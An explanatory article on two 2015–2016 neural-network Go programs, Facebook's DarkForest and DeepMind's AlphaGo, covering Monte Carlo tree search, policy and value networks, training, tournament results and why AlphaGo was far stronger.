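# DarkForest and AlphaGo: two neural-network Go programs of 2015 and 2016, and why one was far ahead

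## What did Go programs look like before 2015, and what had neural networks added?

AlphaGo and DarkForest are two computer programs from 2015 that play Go, an East Asian board game for two players. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo, and Facebook AI Research built DarkForest. Both programs combine a search through possible continuations of the game with a convolutional neural network, the kind of network behind most advances in image recognition at the time. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, described the program. Tian and Zhu (2015) had already presented DarkForest in November, in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network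 and Long-Term Prediction*. AlphaGo was far stronger. Because the two companies worked on the same problem at the same time with similar tools, comparing their programs is a way to examine whether a technical lead comes from ideas, from engineering and hardware, or from staff and time.

Both teams built on earlier work. A search method from 2006 had brought Go programs to strong amateur level, and two papers from December 2014 had shown that a neural network could choose good moves without searching.

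### The game and its ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, which removes the group from the board. The *ko* rule forbids a move that recreates the position from before the opponent's last move, since otherwise both sides could capture and recapture the same stone forever. The game ends when both players pass, and the winner is the one who controls more of the board by occupying or surrounding points. White usually receives some extra points, the *komi*, for moving second.

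Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu (30k) for a beginner down to 1k, then from 1 dan (1d) up to 9d on KGS, an online Go server for people and programs. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1p to 9p. A gap in amateur rank corresponds to a number of handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. In an example from KGS's *Rating System*, a 2d and a 3k have an even game if the 3k starts with four stones. KGS calculates each rank from the ranked games of the past 180 days. Because it rates programs the same way as people, its ranks became a common measure of strength in computer Go.

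Researchers also rate programs on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in points into a chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. A lead of 230 points gives about a 79% chance, since 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27 and 1/1.27 is about 0.79. Silver and colleagues equate that lead with roughly one amateur dan on KGS, so a player two ranks stronger should win about 93% of even games. (Their methods section mistakenly prints the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten, which would give only 64% for a 230-point lead.)

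### Why the chess approach failed

A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, stops at some depth, and scores the positions it has reached. Both searching and scoring are harder in Go. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and that Go has about 250 and 150. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. No program searches all the sequences in either game, but a chess program can stop early because the pieces left on the board are a fair guide to who is ahead.

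Go has no such shortcut. Clark and Storkey (2014) explain in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that the number of stones on each side is a poor indicator of who is winning, and programmers had not found good rules to replace it. Positions are also very sensitive to detail, because one added stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, and therefore who wins the game.

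### Monte Carlo tree search

Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, presented a way round the scoring problem in 2006. The program does not score a position by rule. It plays the game out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and counts who wins. Each of these fast games is a *rollout*. A single rollout is almost worthless as evidence, but the average of thousands is a usable estimate. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these averages to decide where to look next. Every simulation has four steps:

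1. **Select.** From the current position, the program follows the tree of moves it has built so far, at each point taking the move with the best mix of good results and few trials, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expand.** It adds a new position there.
3. **Roll out.** It plays a fast game from that position to the end.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the counts of every position along the path.

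For example, suppose Black is to move and the program has run 20 simulations, spread over three candidate moves. UCT, a common selection rule, adds a bonus of c × √(ln N / n) to each move's win rate, where N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that went through that move, and c is a constant, here 1.

| Black's move | Simulations | Black's wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
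| A | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Move A has the highest total, so simulation 21 goes through A. The program picks White's replies by the same rule from White's side, adds a position to the tree and plays a rollout, which Black loses. A now has 7 wins from 11 simulations. Its total drops to 1.16, below B's, so simulation 22 goes through B. Over many thousands of simulations, the tree grows deeper under good moves than under bad ones. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations. In theory the choice converges on perfect play, although a real search stops far short of that.

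The method wastes computation at the start, when there may be 250 moves to try and the counts are too small to separate good moves from bad. Its rollouts are also games between very weak players, so their results are often wrong for positions where one side has to find an exact sequence of moves.

Neural networks can help with both problems. A *policy network* takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. The program uses these probabilities in the select and expand steps. When a position enters the tree, it narrows the search by concentrating on the likely moves or leaving out the unlikely ones. A probability used this way is called a *search prior*. In the example, a prior of 0.6 on B and 0.05 on A would have sent the early simulations to B before any rollout had finished. A *value network* also takes in a position, but it outputs a single number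 that estimates who will win. In the roll-out step, the program can average this estimate with the rollout's result or use it instead, which lets the search stop sooner.

### The best programs of 2015

The strongest programs before AlphaGo all used MCTS. Coulom's Crazy Stone and its rival Zen were commercial programs, and each had reached 6d on KGS. Pachi, the strongest open-source program, was ranked 2d, and Fuego, also open source, was a little weaker. These programs already had something like a policy, though without a deep network. Crazy Stone, for instance, guided its search with a large collection of stone patterns from expert games and chose the moves in its rollouts with a faster set of learned preferences.

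In a tournament at five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues measured Elo ratings of 1929 for Crazy Stone, 1888 for Zen, 1298 for Pachi and 1148 for Fuego. GNU Go, an older program without MCTS that is a standard opponent in this literature, was rated 431 and has a KGS rank of 5k. The Elo ratings and KGS ranks do not quite agree. At 230 points per rank, Crazy Stone's 631-point lead over Pachi equals less than three ranks, but their KGS ranks are four apart. The KGS ranks are only a rough guide because they are the highest that any version of a program reached online, and that version was not always the one on sale.

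Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a 9p, by 2.5 points, but with four handicap stones. Later that year it played a best-of-five match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a strong amateur ranked 6d. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match.

### Networks that predict human moves

Neural networks had a long and mostly disappointing history in Go. In the 1990s, researchers trained small networks on games a program played against itself (self-play) to predict which player would own each part of the board. These networks were predecessors of the value network. The best known of these programs, NeuroGo, reached about 13 kyu on the full board.

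The work that led to the 2014 papers aimed instead to predict the next move of a strong human player. Training on positions from human games adjusts a neural network to give a higher probability to the move the human chose. Accuracy is the share of unseen positions in which the move the network rates most probable is the human's move. A convolutional network suits this task because it processes the board as an image. It slides small filters across the grid to detect local arrangements of stones, and each further layer combines the patterns detected by the layer below into larger ones.

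Sutskever and Nair (2008), in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network of only two layers. It predicted about 34% of expert moves, and a combination of several networks predicted 37%. Clark and Storkey point out that the accuracy of one of these networks fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves as an input, so it may have relied largely on guessing that the next stone would land near the last one. The network was also no more accurate than older techniques. Crazy Stone's patterns predicted 35% of expert moves, and by 2013 the best system built on hand-made features had reached 41%. None of these predictors played well on its own, and GNU Go beat several of them.

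#### Clark and Storkey's eight layers

Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, of the University of Edinburgh, left the previous moves out of their network's input because they wanted it to choose moves from the board position, not from the experts' recent moves. They also expected that a network that relied on the last move would make mistakes in real play, where that move might be a blunder. Their network has seven convolutional layers, with 32 to 64 filters each, and one fully connected layer on top. They trained it separately on 81,000 professional games from GoGoD, a commercial collection, and on 86,000 games between strong players on KGS. Each run took about four days on a single graphics card.

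Accuracy was 41.1% on the professional games and 44.4% on the KGS games. Clark and Storkey built the symmetry of the board into the filters, so that a mirrored position always yields a mirrored answer. When they removed this feature from a smaller test network, accuracy fell from 36.8% to 35.0%.

The networks then played without search, choosing each move as the most probable one after a single evaluation of the position. They won between 85% and 91% of their games against GNU Go, and 12% to 14% against Fuego at ten seconds per move. Clark and Storkey did not test them against Pachi. From these results they estimated their networks' rank at about 4k to 5k, which relies on other estimates of how strong GNU Go and Fuego were at those settings. Even the smaller test network won about 70% of its games against GNU Go, although it predicted human moves less accurately than some earlier systems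 that could barely play. This supports their decision to leave out the move history, but they never trained a matching network that included it, so depth could equally be the reason.

#### Maddison and colleagues' twelve layers

Ten days later, Chris Maddison of the University of Toronto, Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, by then at Google, presented a larger network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). They collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games, set 2 million aside for testing, and trained a twelve-layer network on the rest, using 50 graphics processors in parallel. The network's inputs included the five most recent turns and the rank of the player to move. The rank input let it learn from weaker players' games without copying their level, because the team set the rank to 9d when the network played. Against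 a fixed opponent, it won 68% of games at that setting and 49% when set to 1d.

The twelve-layer network predicted 55.2% of the human moves, and the human move was among its ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. Huang, a 6d player, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions. Larger networks played much better. A three-layer network with 16 filters per layer predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while the twelve-layer network won 97%.

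| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 41.1% (GoGoD), 44.4% (KGS) | 55.2% (KGS) |
| Wins against GNU Go | 85–91% | 97% |
| Wins against Pachi | not tested | 47% (10,000 rollouts per move), 11% (100,000) |
| Wins against Fuego | 12–14% (10 seconds per move) | 23% (10,000 rollouts per move), 12.5% (100,000) |
| Search added | no | yes, in a first trial |

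The eleven-point gap in accuracy on KGS games overstates the difference between the networks, because only the larger one received recent moves as input. Silver and colleagues later found that a network of similar design predicted 47.6% of moves from little more than the colours of the stones, and 54.7% when the age of each stone was added. The larger network was still the better player. It won 33% of its games against the same version of Fuego at ten seconds per move, even though Fuego ran on faster processors than in Clark and Storkey's test.

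Maddison and colleagues also joined the network to MCTS, which Clark and Storkey had named as the obvious next step. The search ran about 47,000 rollouts per second, but the network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, so it could process only one position for every 55 rollouts. They therefore sent new positions to the graphics processor in batches and kept the search running, adding the network's move predictions to the tree when they were ready. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games with 100,000 rollouts per move, and in 68% with 10,000.

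The combined program's 87% win rate against the bare network is worth about 325 Elo points, and the bare network's 11% against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts is a deficit of about 360. If such differences simply added up, the combined program would have been roughly Pachi's equal and still well short of Zen and Crazy Stone. That is only a guess, since programs often gain less against unrelated opponents than against close variants of themselves, and Maddison and colleagues published no games between the combined program and an outside opponent. They did see why the network and search might work well together. The network was good at shape and standard openings but sometimes misjudged whether a large group was alive, which search is good at settling. Their program still relied entirely on rollouts to judge who was winning.

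## How did Facebook's DarkForest work, and how strong was it?

Yuandong Tian of Facebook AI Research and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University started DarkForest as a stronger version of the network that Maddison and colleagues had trained, and added search later. Three of their bots, darkforest, darkfores1 and darkfores2, are policy networks that choose every move without searching. Their strongest bot, darkfmcts3, adds MCTS to darkfores2.

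### The network

The input to the network is a stack of 19-by-19 grids, called planes, each of which records one kind of fact about every point on the board. Tian and Zhu used up to 25 of them:

| Planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 6 | Groups with one, two, and three or more liberties, separately for each player |
| 3 | The player's own stones, the opponent's stones, and empty points |
| 1 | A point where the *ko* rule forbids a move |
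| 2 | How recently each player placed each stone |
| 9 | Player rank |
| 1 | The edge of the board |
| 1 | Distance from the centre |
| 2 | Points closer to the player's own stones, and points closer to the opponent's |

The recency planes give a stone placed t moves ago the value e^(−0.1t), which is 1 for a new stone, 0.37 after ten moves and 0.05 after thirty. This steers the network towards the current fight. The first 21 planes are the standard set, which darkforest used. The last four made little difference in tests, though the later bots used them.

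Maddison and colleagues had used 36 planes, some of which required the program to try out each move first, for instance to count the liberties a stone would have afterwards. Tian and Zhu left those out. The older network had also mostly distinguished black from white, while Tian and Zhu described nearly everything as "own" or "opponent's" so that a single output could choose moves for either colour.

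The network has twelve convolutional layers, with 384 filters in each layer after the first. Every layer keeps the full grid. Image-recognition networks often shrink the grid by merging neighbouring points, but this made DarkForest worse. A network of this size predicted 57.1% of human moves on KGS games, against 55.2% for Maddison and colleagues' network. With 512 filters per layer, accuracy rose only to 57.3%, and it fell slightly when this wider network had 16 or 17 layers.

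Making the network smaller weakened it. Tian and Zhu trained a version with 144 filters per layer, which gave it about as many adjustable weights as Maddison and colleagues' older network. This version won 43% of 300 games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations (which Tian and Zhu call "rollouts") per move. The older network had won 47% and the full-width darkforest won 67%, so much of darkforest's advantage over the older network probably came from its size.

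Tian and Zhu trained darkforest on about 145,000 games from KGS, and the later bots on about 75,000 professional games from GoGoD. Clark and Storkey had used the same two collections. Each training step used 256 positions from games at different stages. When Tian and Zhu did not mix the stages, the network quickly overfitted, learning quirks of its recent examples at the expense of general patterns. They also rotated and mirrored the positions, which turns one position into as many as eight. A network took about two weeks to train on one machine.

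### Predicting three moves instead of one

Earlier networks learned to predict only the next move that the human played in each position. DarkForest's main new idea was to predict the next three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's move after that. Each prediction has its own output, which assigns a probability to every point on the board. In a game, the program needs only the first prediction.

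Suppose that in a game record Black threatens to capture a stone, White saves it, and Black then attacks a nearby group that the exchange has weakened. Given the position before the threat, a network with one output learns only that Black made the threat. A network with three outputs also has to predict the attack, so its layers must detect what on the board made the threat worth playing. Tian and Zhu hoped that this would help the network learn plans rather than isolated moves, and that three moves per position would give it more to learn from.

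Tian and Zhu looked for the effect in the gradients, which specify how to change each weight in the network to make the right answer more probable. The calculation starts at the outputs and works back through the layers. With three predictions, the average gradient near the output was 2.41 times as large as with one, but in the first layer it was only 1.18 times as large. They interpret this to mean that the signals from the three predictions partly cancel on the way back, leaving mostly the part that matters for training. The measurement does not confirm this, since the first-layer figure would be similar if the second and third predictions simply had little influence there. In a later article, *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016), Tian explains the choice of three predictions more simply, saying that a richer gradient makes the network easier to train.

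The evidence from play is stronger. Tian and Zhu trained networks to predict one, two or three moves and tested each repeatedly during training, with 300 games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations. The networks that predicted two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the network that predicted one. Predicting more than three moves added little.

Accuracy at predicting the next move, however, barely changed. Playing strength can improve without a matching rise in accuracy because accuracy counts every move equally, while one or two critical moves often decide a game. A network can match human players on a hundred routine moves and still lose by missing the one that saves a large group. For the same reason, DarkForest's two-point lead in accuracy over Maddison and colleagues' network is a poor guide to how much better it played.

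KataGo, a later open-source Go program that learns from self-play, also has an extra output that predicts the opponent's reply. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the 2019 paper on KataGo, credits the idea to Tian and Zhu and reports a modest but clear benefit. The extra output counts for only 0.15 times as much as the main one in training, and KataGo never uses it to choose a move.

### Three bots without search

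Tian and Zhu tested the three network-only bots against Pachi and Fuego. The win rates below come from an early version of their paper, and each is based on 300 games.

| | darkforest | darkfores1 | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | KGS | GoGoD | GoGoD |
| Moves predicted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Input planes | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Wins against Pachi (10,000 simulations) | 67% | 87% | 94% |
| Wins against Pachi (100,000) | 23% | 52% | 74% |
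| Wins against Fuego (10,000) | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| Wins against Fuego (100,000) | 52% | 79% | 91% |
| Strength on KGS | 1d–2d | slightly above darkforest | 3d |

The final version of the paper reports that darkfores2, playing without search, won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, a strong search program, at 100,000 simulations. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% against Pachi at the same setting.

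Darkfores1 was roughly 200 Elo points stronger than darkforest against Pachi, but the gain cannot all be due to predicting three moves, because Tian and Zhu also changed the training games and the input planes. They suspected that training on professional games helped, since the KGS games contain more bad moves. For darkfores2, they changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They had kept it constant for the first two bots, and adjusting it, a routine piece of tuning, added about 160 Elo points against Pachi at both settings.

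On KGS, darkforest played some 2,000 games against people in about three months, winning 56% of those against 1d players and 47% of those against 3d players. The darkfores1 bot won 82% and 62%, though it had played only 29 games against 3d players. These were free games, which do not affect rank, and Tian and Zhu acknowledge that the human players may not have given them full attention. The 3d rank of darkfores2 is firmer evidence because it played as a ranked bot.

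Players of about 3d to 4d commented that the bot played like a human but was a bit weak in local tactics, and its losses fit that description. It made good shapes and judged the whole board well, but it often let a large group die. Sometimes it lost a capturing race, in which each player tries to fill the liberties of the other's group first. In other games it failed to make two eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that make a group impossible to capture. More rarely, it misjudged a ladder, a chase across the board in which the threatened group is always one move from capture. Strong players see how a ladder will end and do not play it out, so ladders seldom appear in their game records and the network had few examples to learn from.

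Tian also writes that the network often ranked capturing in a *ko* as its first choice, even when the *ko* was worth little and the opponent could use the extra move to save a large group. It sometimes played elsewhere on the board for no good reason while a local fight was still unsettled. Tian compares its play to the moves a strong player makes without thinking.

### How darkfmcts3 searches

Search was the obvious way to fix tactical mistakes. In darkfmcts3, the network's only role in MCTS is to select which moves the search may consider.

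When a new position enters the tree, the network assigns a probability to every legal move. In the early version, the program takes the most probable moves in order until their probabilities add up to more than 0.8. If the leading moves have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06, it keeps the first three, which add up to 0.82. According to Tian, the search considers the network's top three or five moves. DarkForest uses the probabilities only to filter moves, not as a search prior among those that remain, so the UCT selection rule treats the move at 0.12 exactly like the move at 0.45.

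DarkForest's search also waits for the network to evaluate a position before expanding it, unlike that of Maddison and colleagues. This guarantees that every branch starts from the network's suggestions, but it slows the search. On a 16-thread machine, the basic search could run 16,000 rollouts per second. With the network, it took six seconds to run 1,000 simulations, or about 170 per second. Even then, the graphics processors were busy only about 30% of the time.

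To judge a position, the program plays the game out from there (a rollout), using rules modelled on Pachi's. The rules match three-by-three patterns, respond when a group is down to its last liberty, find the key point that stops an enclosed group from making two eyes, and avoid moves that leave the player's own stones open to immediate capture. The rollout ends when both players have only self-destructive moves left. DarkForest has no value network, so the search estimates who is winning only from these games.

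Tian and Zhu first tested this design with a small number of simulations, and the results were mixed:

| | darkforest | darkfores1 | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (1,000 simulations) against the same network without search | 90% | 87% | 62.5% |
| Network alone against Pachi (10,000) | 67% | 87% | 94% |
| Search (1,000) against Pachi (10,000) | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Search (5,000) against Pachi (10,000) | 94% | 91% | 95.5% |

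With 1,000 simulations, search made the two better networks weaker against Pachi. This happened even though Pachi had been able to search during its opponent's turn against the networks alone and could no longer do so. Tian and Zhu suggest that a short search improves local tactics but worsens the network's evaluation of the whole board, which was its main advantage over Pachi. Ignoring the network's probabilities probably contributed. In 200 games between darkforest with search and darkforest alone, the search chose the network's top-ranked move 23% of the time when it had at least three candidates, counting the first 300 moves of each game. A random choice among four candidates would give about the same figure. After the filter had selected the candidates, the network's ranking had almost no influence, and the choice depended on a small number of unreliable rollouts.

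More simulations solved this. At 5,000, all three networks did better with search than without it, and in the final version of the paper, darkfmcts3 won all 250 of its games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations. The version that played on KGS ran 75,000 simulations per move in 13 seconds, about 5,800 per second, on 44 graphics processors and one Xeon CPU. Facebook AI Research later released the code and the trained networks. The public program runs on one machine with one to four graphics processors and lacks the careful tuning of the competition version, so its results don't show how strong darkfmcts3 was. The program later became part of ELF, Facebook's software framework for game research, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes.

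### Results against programs and professionals

On KGS, darkfmcts3 held a stable rank of 5d, two ranks above darkfores2 on its own. It was one rank below Zen and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6d.

DarkForest's first major tournament was the monthly KGS event on 10 January 2016, where it used 64 graphics processors and ran about 110,000 simulations per move. It won five of its seven games and came third of eight, behind Zen and the Korean program DolBaram, which won six each. Zen ran on 64 processor cores and DolBaram on 18, with no graphics processors listed for either.

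Both of darkfmcts3's losses were on time. The organiser's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), describes its position as won against Zen and probably lost against DolBaram. Each player had 29 minutes, followed by overtime at ten moves per 30 seconds (KGS, 2016). At 13 seconds per move, the program would have used up its 29 minutes after about 134 moves, and then had to average no more than 3 seconds per move.

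Tian and Zhu attribute the loss to Zen to a bug in time management and write that the program would otherwise have won the tournament, but the result table makes this doubtful. A win over Zen would have brought darkfmcts3 level with DolBaram on six wins. If every other result had stayed the same, the two would also have tied on their opponents' total wins, with 22 each. The next tie-break adds up the wins of the opponents a program has beaten, and DolBaram would have led it by 17 to 16. Still, the bug made DarkForest lose a game it should have won against the strongest program in the field, and that game is better evidence of its strength than its final place.

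The UEC Cup, an annual tournament at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, took place on 19 and 20 March. DarkForest lost to Zen and Crazy Stone on the first day and finished it eighth of 32 programs (Yamashita, 2016, *UEC cup 1st day result*). The top 16 played a knockout on the second day, and DarkForest reached the final but lost to Zen again.

The two finalists then each played Koichi Kobayashi, a 9-dan professional, on 23 March, with three handicap stones. DarkForest resigned after 231 moves, while Zen won by 4.5 points, according to the game records in *Densei matches*. Three stones made the games harder than usual for the programs, which had mostly received four in the three previous years. Crazy Stone, the only one to play with three in those years, had lost in 2015.

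In July 2016, according to computer-go.info, DarkForest lost to two professionals, a 9p and a 6p, with two handicap stones, and won two games against 6d amateurs to whom it gave two stones. In August, it lost to Andy Liu, a 1p, with three stones. These results are uneven and come from single games, possibly played by different versions of the program, so they cannot establish its strength to within a rank. Like the Kobayashi game, they suggest that DarkForest was a very strong amateur but still some way below professional level.

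### Weaknesses that remained

Search reduced the network's tactical mistakes but did not eliminate them, partly because the filter let darkfmcts3 consider only the network's top three or five moves. If the one move that saves a group is not among them, the program will not find it, however long it searches. Tian gives an example from AlphaGo's five-game match against the Korean professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Lee's 78th move was the turning point of the fourth game, the only one he won, and DarkForest's network ranked that move 31st.

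Because the network supplied the candidate moves for the search, darkfmcts3 kept the network's habit of sometimes playing elsewhere when it needed to answer a local threat. As is typical of MCTS, it also played bad moves when it was behind, and so fell further behind. In a losing position, nearly every rollout ends in defeat whatever the program plays, so the win rates no longer distinguish a stubborn defence from a pointless move.

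The rollouts were the hardest part to improve. They have to get the life and death of every group roughly right, because one wrong move in a capturing race can reverse the result. In early 2016, Tian replaced part of the Pachi-style rules with a fast move predictor trained on human games. It matched the human move about 30% of the time and took 6 to 7 microseconds per move, but it still judged positions poorly, with an error rate of about 26% even after move 280, when most games are nearly over. Tian concluded that rollouts still needed hand-written rules for complicated fights, because these fights require the right move every time and a trained predictor only makes it probable. The programmers of Zen and Crazy Stone told Tian at the UEC Cup that they had spent years collecting such rules and knew no good way to learn them from game records.

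## How did AlphaGo work, and how strong was it in October 2015?

Like DarkForest, AlphaGo guided MCTS with a policy network trained on human games. It also had a value network, which its search used along with rollouts to estimate who was winning. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict human moves, then improved a copy of it through self-play, and finally trained the value network on games played by the improved copy. A separate, much simpler component chose the moves in the rollouts.

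| Component | Training data | Training time on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) | Role during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained policy network | 28.4 million positions from KGS | about 3 weeks | Supplies the search priors |
| Self-play policy network | 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself | 1 day | None, but its games train the value network |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 1 week | Estimates who will win |
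| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server | not published | Plays the rollouts |

### The policy network

The policy network has 13 convolutional layers. Each layer except the last has 192 filters, half as many as DarkForest's. Many of the 48 input planes hold the same kind of information as DarkForest's, such as the positions of the stones, their liberties and their age. Others record what would happen if the player moved at each point: how many stones the move would capture, how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and how many liberties the new stone's group would have. Tian and Zhu left such planes out of DarkForest. Two more planes, which DarkForest also lacks, mark the moves that win or escape a ladder. The program finds these moves with a small search before it runs the network.

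The training games were played on KGS by players ranked 6d to 9d, and the collection was the same size as the one Maddison and colleagues had used. On a million held-out positions, the network used in AlphaGo's matches predicted 55.4% of the human moves. A larger, slower network reached 57.0%, the best figure Silver and colleagues report. DarkForest's network predicted 57.1% on its own KGS test games, so AlphaGo's advantage is unlikely to have come from predicting human moves more accurately.

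The search examines fewer positions when the network is slower, which can cancel out a gain in accuracy. With 256 filters per layer, accuracy rose to 55.9%, and the wider network beat the 192-filter one in 67% of games without search. But each evaluation took 7.1 milliseconds instead of 4.8, and when each network guided a search, the wider one won only 55% of games. Averaging the wider network's predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised accuracy to 57.0% but took 55.3 milliseconds per position. A search that used this average won only 5% of games against the match version. AlphaGo therefore picks one of the eight orientations at random for each evaluation, and the differences average out over the many positions in the search.

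### Improving the network through self-play

The second policy network started as a copy of the first. In each of 10,000 rounds of training, it played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. The pool gained a new version every 500 rounds. The variety of opponents kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

After each round, training changed the network's weights, ρ, according to the rule

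Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the move a that it played in position s, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move that the network played becomes slightly more probable in similar positions after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. One game is weak evidence of which moves were good, because a lost game usually contains many good moves, but across a million games the good moves turn up more often in wins. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions instead of from examples of correct ones.

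The team went through the whole training sequence twice. On the second pass, they subtracted the value network's estimate from the game result z, so an unexpected win changed the weights much more than a win from an already winning position. This made the policy network slightly stronger.

Without any search, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network and 85% against Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. Darkfores2, trained only on human games, had won 72.6% against Pachi at that setting. If the two tests were comparable, AlphaGo's self-play network was about 130 Elo points stronger than darkfores2 against this opponent, which is less than one amateur rank and much smaller than the gap between the complete programs.

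### The value network and its training data

The value network has nearly the same structure as the policy network, with one extra input plane for the colour of the player to move. Its output ranges from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate for a position and the result of the game.

Training the value network on human games failed because the network memorised the results of those games and learned much less about what makes a position good. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The KGS collection contains 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per game. Successive positions differ by one stone, and all the positions in a game share the same result. A network can therefore reduce its training error by recognising which game a position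 comes from, which does not help with a new game.

Silver and colleagues solved the problem by taking only one position from each game. This required some 30 million games, far more than any collection of human games could supply, so they had their policy networks play them. They produced each game in three stages:

1. The program picked a random number between 1 and 450, for example 120. The human-trained network played the first 119 moves for both sides.
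2. The program played move 120 completely at random from the legal moves.
3. The self-play network played both sides until the game ended.

Only the position after the random move, with the game's final result, went into the training set. The random move and the more varied play of the human-trained network made the positions more diverse. The self-play network alone played the rest of the game, so the result was a fair sample of how games end when that network plays both sides from the position.

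With this data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. The training error rose because the network could no longer memorise results, but the error on new positions fell by more than a third. In his retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The 2016 figures are far higher, at 1.28 million games for the policy network and more than 30 million for the value network.

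Overfitting could also be prevented without generating millions of games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a single network on KGS games to predict both the next move and the winner. They prevented overfitting by giving the error in predicting the winner a hundredth of the weight of the error in predicting the move. They reported this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which is mainly about AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games.

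The value network estimates the likely winner if the self-play network plays both sides, which only approximates the result under perfect play. The quality of the player matters, because AlphaGo was weaker with a value network that estimated results for the human-trained policy. The value network was also consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts at predicting who had won expert games. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts in which the self-play network chose every move, with 15,000 times less computation. Those rollouts require 15,000 network evaluations, for 100 games of about 150 moves each, while the value network needs one.

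### How the search chooses moves

AlphaGo's search has the usual four steps of MCTS, but it uses the policy network's probabilities as search priors, and it judges positions in two ways. In the select step, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, on the scale from −1 to +1. N is the number of those simulations, and P is the move's search prior. The bonus u favours moves that the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the search tries them. In full, u is P / (1 + N) multiplied by a constant, 5, and by the square root of the total number of simulations from that position.

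When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program combines the value network's estimate, v, with the result of one rollout, z:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

AlphaGo set λ to 0.5, which gave the two equal weight. It then added V to the averages of all the moves along the path.

The numbers in this example are invented. Black has three possible moves, and the search has run 100 simulations from this position. The square root of 100 is 10, so u equals 50 × P / (1 + N).

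| Black's move | Prior (P) | Simulations (N) | Average result (Q) | Bonus (u) | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 59 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.10 | 12 | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Move B has the highest total, so the next simulation goes through B. It reaches a new position that the value network scores at −0.2 for Black, and Black loses the rollout, which counts as −1. The combined result is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. This lowers B's average from 0.22 to 0.19 and its total to 0.68. Move A now has the highest total, at 0.70, so the following simulation goes through A.

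The priors have a large effect. If all three moves had a prior of one third, C's total before this simulation would be 1.23, the highest of the three, and the search would choose C even though C had produced the worst results. DarkForest's search treated all candidates that passed its filter as equally likely in this way. AlphaGo's search spent little time on unlikely moves at first, but it kept every legal move in the tree and could explore any of them more if the results were good.

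Like other MCTS programs, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, which is less sensitive to a few lucky results than choosing the move with the best average. If those two moves differ, it searches longer. It keeps the relevant part of the search tree for its next turn, continues to search while the opponent thinks, and resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%.

#### Why the weaker policy network guides the search

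The self-play network played better, but the search worked better with priors from the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to find the single best one. A network that imitates people therefore spreads its probability over more moves.

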